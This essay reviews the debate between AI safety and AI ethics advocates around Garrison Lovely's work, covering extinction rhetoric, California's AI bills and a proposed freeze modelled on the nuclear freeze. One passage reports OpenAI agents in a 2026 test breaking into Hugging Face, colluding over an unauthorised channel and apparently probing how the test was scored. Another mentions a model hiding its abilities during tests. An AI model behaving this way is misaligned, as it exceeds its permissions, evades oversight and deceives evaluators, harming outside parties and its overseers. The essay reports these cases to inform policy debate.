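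Altman's record is harder to interpret. Months before he helped found OpenAI, he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He had no chatbot to sell then, so the remark is poor evidence of marketing, though he said it jokingly. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". By that November, when OpenAI was much closer to making a profit, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. Lovely takes this as a sign that talk of extinction becomes less useful to a chief executive as his company succeeds. But the change wasn't steady. In May 2023, Altman left extinction out of his answer when senators asked about his worst fears, yet he signed the extinction statement the same month.

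Lovely partly accepts the critics' suspicion. In a Current Affairs interview, *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, he said there was "some truth" to the idea that companies talk about extinction to hype their products or put off regulation, and that there were specific examples of it. But he doubts that this explains the fear as a whole. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper that tests the distraction argument premise by premise, offers a simpler account of why fear and investment grew together. ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

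Deborah Raji made a narrower claim, suggesting that if the technology giants know they have to be the bad guy in some way, "they would prefer for it to be abstract and long-term in timeline". Lovely finds this far more plausible than the idea that they want the public to think their products might kill everyone. He is right, because Raji's claim doesn't require a conspiracy, and companies could have this preference whether or not they believed in the danger. It also fits Altman's remark, days before OpenAI's board fired him, that current models were fine and the next couple of generations probably wouldn't need heavy regulation.

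Raji's explanation works less well now than in 2023, because the danger is no longer so distant. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he placed the danger within the decade. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes his warning that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Someone who quits his job to say this is probably not trying to sell the company's products. Merchant reports that researchers still at both companies said they were worried too, and that two more AI employees quit.

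This makes it likely that many people who build AI really do fear it, but then it is strange that they keep building it. In *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*, Merchant (2026) put that puzzle to the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, had given Lovely one answer in 2023. He said some people in Silicon Valley are attracted to a machine that will either make them "king-emperor of earth" or kill everybody. Less excitable people can keep building because they think a competitor would do it anyway, and neither group has to be lying about the danger.

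### Does the fear exaggerate what AI can do?

The exaggeration claim matters even to people who don't care about extinction, because overestimating AI can hurt people today. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and that people who don't know the technology are more likely to accept its wrong answers. A doctor who has heard that AI may soon outsmart humanity might reasonably assume that it can summarize an appointment.

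Lovely accepts much of this. In the Current Affairs interview, he discussed reports of ChatGPT inventing parts of hospital notes and said AI systems were not ready for some uses. He thought much past research on automation had exaggerated how many jobs would disappear. He also allowed that there might be "really difficult problems in the underlying technology" that nobody will ever quite solve. But he called it remarkable that language models work as well as they do, and when he announced his book, he objected to who was applying deep learning and what they were using it for, rather than to the method itself.

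In the interview he described the progress since 2012, when a deep learning system called AlexNet won an image recognition contest and made researchers take a neglected method seriously. Much of the progress after that came from computing power, data and better algorithms. Experts had repeatedly expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on various tests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad.

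His most memorable example is LeCun's January 2022 prediction that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Lovely reports that ChatGPT-3.5 answered correctly at once. That one success was enough to refute LeCun, because he was claiming that the method had a permanent limit. This is one bad prediction, and people have also made plenty that overestimated AI.

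Critics have also said that AI systems lack initiative. Myers West, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni and the complex systems researcher Melanie Mitchell told Lovely in 2023 that they had seen no convincing evidence of AI becoming more autonomous. That was reasonable to say of the chatbots of the time. In July 2026, however, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found the following month that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

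After that, nobody can dismiss AI's capabilities as hype. In a more ordinary example, from the review of Lovely's book, Claude's answers made an engineer feel obsolete. Marcetic may still be right about hospitals, since a system can be excellent at breaking into computers and unreliable in patient care. But the general claim that these systems don't really work can no longer be defended, and Lovely was right to warn the left against relying on it. He quoted the AI ethics researcher Kristian Lum, who wrote in May 2023 that her field would lose its credibility if it kept describing large language models as snake oil.

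Strong capabilities alone don't establish extinction risk, however. The usual argument, as the 2024 Jacobin story describes it, has several more steps. AI systems must become good enough at research to improve their own designs. Companies must run them in huge numbers, perhaps as billions of digital workers. The systems must have goals that conflict with ours. Stephen Hawking compared this conflict to the one between a dam builder's plans and an anthill. Finally, people must fail to stop the systems. Lovely thinks switching off such a system might be even harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange, because the system would be so valuable, but that is a judgement about politics and money that computer science can't confirm.

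The Hugging Face attack is relevant to only some of these steps. It shows that AI agents can cooperate in ways their developer didn't intend and cause damage outside a test. But according to METR, the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, which is very different from wanting to take over. The attack should make us more worried about control, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

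Lovely responds to this uncertainty by citing the philosopher David Chalmers, who told him that even a 5 percent chance of human-level AI would be worth worrying about. That sounds right, but human-level AI is not the same as extinction, and estimates of the chance of extinction are mostly guesses. In a 2022 survey, nearly half of machine learning researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10 percent or more. Their opinions deserve some weight because they know the technology well. But being good at training models doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction, and nobody has a track record of making such forecasts.

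### Can the fear help its critics?

Brian Merchant accepts much of the distraction argument but thinks fear of extinction from AI may still help the movement against big technology companies. In March 2023 he wrote a newspaper column headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be", which he discussed the next month in an interview with Hendrix (2023) for Tech Policy Press. In his September 2026 essay, he still accuses the industry of "doom marketing" and tells readers they needn't worry that AI will go rogue and kill us all. He would rather they worried about companies that build tools for mass surveillance, generate kill lists for governments and sell software explicitly intended to replace jobs.

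He has a good explanation for why Coxon's warning spread when earlier ones hadn't. In 2023 people could more easily dismiss AI executives as eccentric geeks. By 2026 their companies were far richer, more people knew about their conduct, and the public had seen the cost of data centres and other harms. News of AI models going rogue had also become common.

His essay is a small piece of evidence against the crowding-out claim. People who didn't usually talk about AI asked him that week whether it would kill them, and he told them about surveillance and automation. Their fear of extinction led them to hear about present harms, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. This may not happen often, since most frightened people don't have a technology critic to ask.

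Other left-wing writers treated the fear of extinction as a reason to act against AI companies. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objected to giving ruthless private companies so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes our extinction. On September 15, three days after Merchant's essay, Vox published an interview with Lovely under the headline "The people who fear AI are wasting time fighting each other".

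Some of the fighting is worthwhile, though, because Merchant and Lovely disagree about something important. Merchant writes that AI systems have hacked companies and produced kill lists because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". That fits the kill lists, which somebody ordered, but it fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because the agents were communicating in a way OpenAI hadn't approved. OpenAI is still responsible for what they did, just as the owner of a badly fenced bull is responsible when it gets out. But readers who believe that AI only does what its owners tell it to will see no reason to contain it better.

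## What does he want done, and could both communities support it?

Lovely wants laws that set how careful AI companies must be, rather than relying on their promises. In the Current Affairs interview, he argued that the companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. For him, accountability means legal duties that officials can enforce, inspection by outsiders, and protection for employees who report what their employers are doing.

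Lovely gives whistleblower protection as an example of a demand that Timnit Gebru shares with AI safety policy researchers. One engineer might find that her company's hiring software rejects black applicants, and another might find that a model hides its abilities during tests. Either could lose her job for speaking up, and outsiders would struggle to discover what she knows. The first engineer can report a violation because discrimination is already illegal, but the second may have nothing illegal to report, however dangerous the model is. Safety whistleblowers therefore need laws against dangerous AI practices as well as protection from being fired.

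### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which Democratic state senator Scott Wiener took through California's legislature in 2024, was the bill closest to what Lovely wanted. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to run safety tests. It would also have made companies legally liable for harm, a provision that Michigan Public's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024) called part of the most far-reaching AI regulation in the country.

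The bill let companies write their own safety protocols. An article in The Nation (2024) noted that every company building models of this size would say it already had some. But under the bill, outside auditors would eventually review the protocols, and employees could safely reveal when their company wasn't following them.

The bill's supporters included activists, scientists, AI workers, actors and unions, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. One of its sponsors, Economic Security California Action, works on economic policy rather than AI safety. Elon Musk also sided with the Service Employees International Union in the fight over the bill.

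Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and a group of members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Opponents said it would slow innovation, drive developers out of California, and make people who release models openly responsible for what others did with them. They also said the federal government should regulate the models the bill covered.

Lovely thought these objections showed that the industry didn't really want regulation. According to the subtitle of his *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024), AI's leaders "say they want regulation—until someone tries to regulate them." In Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), he added that the industry especially doesn't want to be liable for harm its models cause.

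The charge fits OpenAI well. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked senators for a federal agency that would license the most powerful models. Fifteen months later his company opposed a state bill that required no licence. OpenAI said the rules should be federal, but that argument is less convincing because Congress was not about to pass any. The charge fits Anthropic less well, because the company asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

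Legislators passed SB 1047 by a large margin, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that he supported the bill's safety aims and promised to keep working with the legislature. His veto letter objected that a law covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*). Lovely blamed industry pressure, as did Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, who told the Los Angeles Times that the veto showed the "enduring power" of the technology industry (*Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024).

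Nobody can prove that lobbying changed Newsom's mind, but his stated reason for the veto is strange. If he thought the bill to prevent AI catastrophes covered too few models, he could have signed it and asked for another. He had also just signed two laws protecting performers from AI imitations, so in this case, at least, worry about catastrophe did not prevent action on a present harm.

Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called "watered-down", and Newsom signed it in 2025. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Center for Data Innovation's *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* (2025). From January 1,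 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers of that size to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026).

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that SB 53 in effect sets a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to follow different safety practices elsewhere. That is a gain for Lovely's side, but California dropped the outside audits, so the public still depends heavily on what companies report about themselves.

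### From regulation to a freeze

All these laws allow companies to keep trying to build AGI. By September 2026, Lovely was asking for much more. His website for *Obsolete* lists a Guardian article of September 10 headlined "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down", and the book, according to its subtitle, explains how to stop the race. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), published two weeks after the article, presents the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as a model.

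His theory gave him a reason to go further than audits and incident reports, which cannot be enough if the Obsoleting Project would be harmful even when the technology works.

Lovely wants that project stopped, and it is much narrower than AI as a whole. He doesn't object to deep learning itself, so "Shut it down" doesn't mean switching off every AI system. A hospital could presumably keep its software for reading scans.

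Inspectors couldn't enforce "Stop building AGI" as it stands, though, because companies train general models without labelling them AGI and find out afterwards what they can do. A freeze would have to forbid something that officials can measure in advance, such as training runs above a certain size.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, have worked out how governments might do this. The plan is theirs, not Lovely's. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research, while people keep access to current, safe applications. Because these governments don't trust each other, they would verify compliance, partly by tracking AI chips.

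A plan like this addresses enforcement, but it makes an alliance with AI ethics harder. Governments would have to monitor computing on a large scale and decide which research is too dangerous, and many ethics researchers have spent their careers warning about surveillance. A freeze would also leave today's biased models in use. It might protect OpenAI and Google from new competitors, since nobody could train a better model than theirs. Lovely would need to combine the freeze with ordinary regulation to avoid entrenching those companies' power.

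Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on new data centres, which would be simpler to enforce because local officials already approve buildings. He argues that it would "give democracy a chance to catch up" (The Nation, 2026). People who live near data centres also have their own reasons to object to them. But a moratorium would not stop companies from training larger models in existing data centres or building data centres abroad.

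### What did the nuclear freeze achieve?

Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in 1980. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and their delivery vehicles. Earlier campaigns often opposed a single weapon, which meant making technical arguments and asking one side to give something up. Forsberg thought the public avoided such campaigns and would support a simple demand that applied to both countries.

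She was right about the public. That year activists put a freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. Ronald Reagan carried those districts, but 59 percent of voters approved the freeze. Similar measures then passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot, in votes covering about a third of the American electorate. On June 12, 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York. Lovely draws on Henry Maar's history *Freeze!*, which concludes that religious groups were the movement's most important backers and calls the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone". Retired admirals, labour unions, pacifists and people who wanted a balanced budget also joined.

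Lovely concludes from this that a radical demand can win mass support if ordinary people understand it and organisers look for allies well beyond the left. That is a sound lesson about building a movement, but it is much less clear that such a movement gets what it asks for.

The superpowers never agreed to Forsberg's freeze. The House of Representatives passed a resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not, and Reagan won 49 states the following year. Reagan publicly attacked the freeze, so one participant's recollection in CounterPunch that he ignored it completely cannot be quite right. Truthout's *Reviving the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* suggests that sympathetic politicians were partly to blame, since some took the proposal to Congress before campaigners had fully mobilised the public.

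Other accounts are more favorable to the movement. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, counts victories in Congress, the fight against the MX missile and the effort to end nuclear testing among the movement's successes. Carrier (2024), in *Where Is the Protest?*, quotes the historian Vincent Intondi, who writes that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev "came within an inch of eliminating all nuclear weapons". But Gorbachev took office nearly three years after the Central Park march and had his own reasons to want disarmament, so it is hard to say how much credit the marchers deserve.

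The scholar David Meyer probably gives the fairest account. He writes that movements against nuclear weapons come and go, and peak when changes in world politics, technology and strategy combine with determined organising. They have sometimes worked. He also warns that "an event is not a social movement", which the organisers of any march against AI should remember.

A partial victory would probably achieve less against AGI than it did against missiles. If campaigners persuade a government to build 50 missiles instead of 100, there are fewer missiles, but if they persuade one company to stop building AGI and a competitor builds it a year later, they have only delayed it by a year. That delay might help, but only if someone uses it to make the technology safer or to extend the freeze.

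Checking compliance would also be harder. In the 1980s, satellites could count missile silos and seismometers could detect large underground nuclear tests. But a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, which is why Scher and colleagues spend so much effort on verification.

Some conservatives reject the comparison for a different reason. Rothman's *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (National Review, 2026) repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Reagan's supporters argued that a nuclear freeze would lock in Soviet advantages. An AI freeze would more likely lock in American ones, so Lovely may find it easier to explain to Americans than to the Chinese government.

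### Rules for the largest models only

A freeze on the largest training runs would revive the dispute between Sarah Myers West and Markus Anderljung over the size threshold in President Biden's executive order, which Myers West called a "massive carveout". SB 1047's $100 million threshold had the same weakness from her point of view, because a company can build a biased hiring tool for a tiny fraction of that.

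Brookings defends SB 53's narrow scope on the grounds that it concentrates on dangers to society as a whole without burdening everyone else who works with AI. This makes sense if the danger comes from unusually capable models and capability depends mostly on size. The Center for Data Innovation objects that smaller models can be capable too. Newsom made a similar point in his veto letter, so the complaint that a law covers too few models can help people who want no law as well as people who want a better one.

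The two communities can settle much of this by supporting separate rules for different things. The European Union's AI Act, which both supported, puts duties on AI of any size used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and further duties on the most powerful general models. But the Act is very long, and an American legislator with the votes for only one short bill would still have to choose between these approaches. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all focused on the largest developers or models.

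### Should anyone be able to download a model?

Openly released models divide the potential allies more deeply. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model, study it and change it. Many people in AI safety think this is reckless for the most capable models. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies if someone later discovers that the model can help build a biological weapon.

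Many people who care about present harms see the same openness as a form of accountability. Researchers can test a downloaded model for racial bias without the company's permission. A university or small business can also run it without paying OpenAI, which matters to people who think a few companies have too much power.

Lovely's principles give reasons both for and against releasing models openly. Open release weakens the big companies' control over the technology, but it also makes restraint much harder to enforce, because a government can inspect a few laboratories far more easily than millions of laptops. If models stay closed, auditors with a legal right to examine them could do some of the testing that ethics researchers want, which would make the companies more accountable but would not reduce their power.

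### Have AI ethics researchers backed a freeze?

The clearest public evidence predates Lovely's campaign. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, Gebru and her co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper replied that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices instead of imaginary digital minds. They wanted the industry restrained but rejected the letter's reasons.

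Other parts of the left have since moved toward a freeze. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the page for a protest planned for October 20, 2026, lists eighteen partner organisations. They include National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and a group called Stop the AI Race. The page prominently quotes someone who believes "AI could kill all humans", so these groups were willing to join a campaign that features a warning many AI ethics researchers consider hype.

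None of the eighteen is an AI ethics research institute. That doesn't prove ethics researchers oppose a freeze, since research institutes often avoid endorsing protests. But Lovely's alliance seems further along among unions and activists than among the academics he first hoped to reconcile. Nurses who fear that a hospital will replace them can join it without taking a position on whether language models understand anything.

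### Bishops, admirals and Steve Bannon

Lovely's nuclear model requires allies on the right, and he has found some. The website for his book *Obsolete* quotes Greg Conti, an editor at large of Compact, a magazine associated with the populist right, who calls it "easily the most important book in the world right now". The site also carries praise from the left-wing broadcaster Krystal Ball and from Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Steve Bannon has also become a critic of the AI industry. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR by McQue (2026), pictures him alongside Gebru.

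The right is divided. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, a column in The American Conservative, Day (2026) agrees with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein that AI systems aren't acting reliably and that this threatens the digital systems people depend on. But Day writes that a consensus against "AI doomerism" is developing among conservatives, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

Day also spends several paragraphs attacking Klein's views on race, sexual assault and immigration before agreeing with him about AI. Someone with Day's politics could march for a freeze and then oppose almost everything an AI ethics researcher wants done about discrimination. The conflict would be even sharper over AI that helps the government find and deport immigrants, which Bannon's supporters may want more of. One of the walkout's partners is called Schools Drop ICE, a reference to the US immigration enforcement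 agency.

The 1980s movement handled such differences by asking for only one thing. A bishop and a feminist could both oppose new missiles without discussing abortion. Lovely could likewise ask only to stop AGI, and in a national vote he would probably gain more supporters than he lost. But that is the AI safety community's demand, and every present harm that organisers leave out to keep Bannon's supporters gives ethics researchers another reason not to join.
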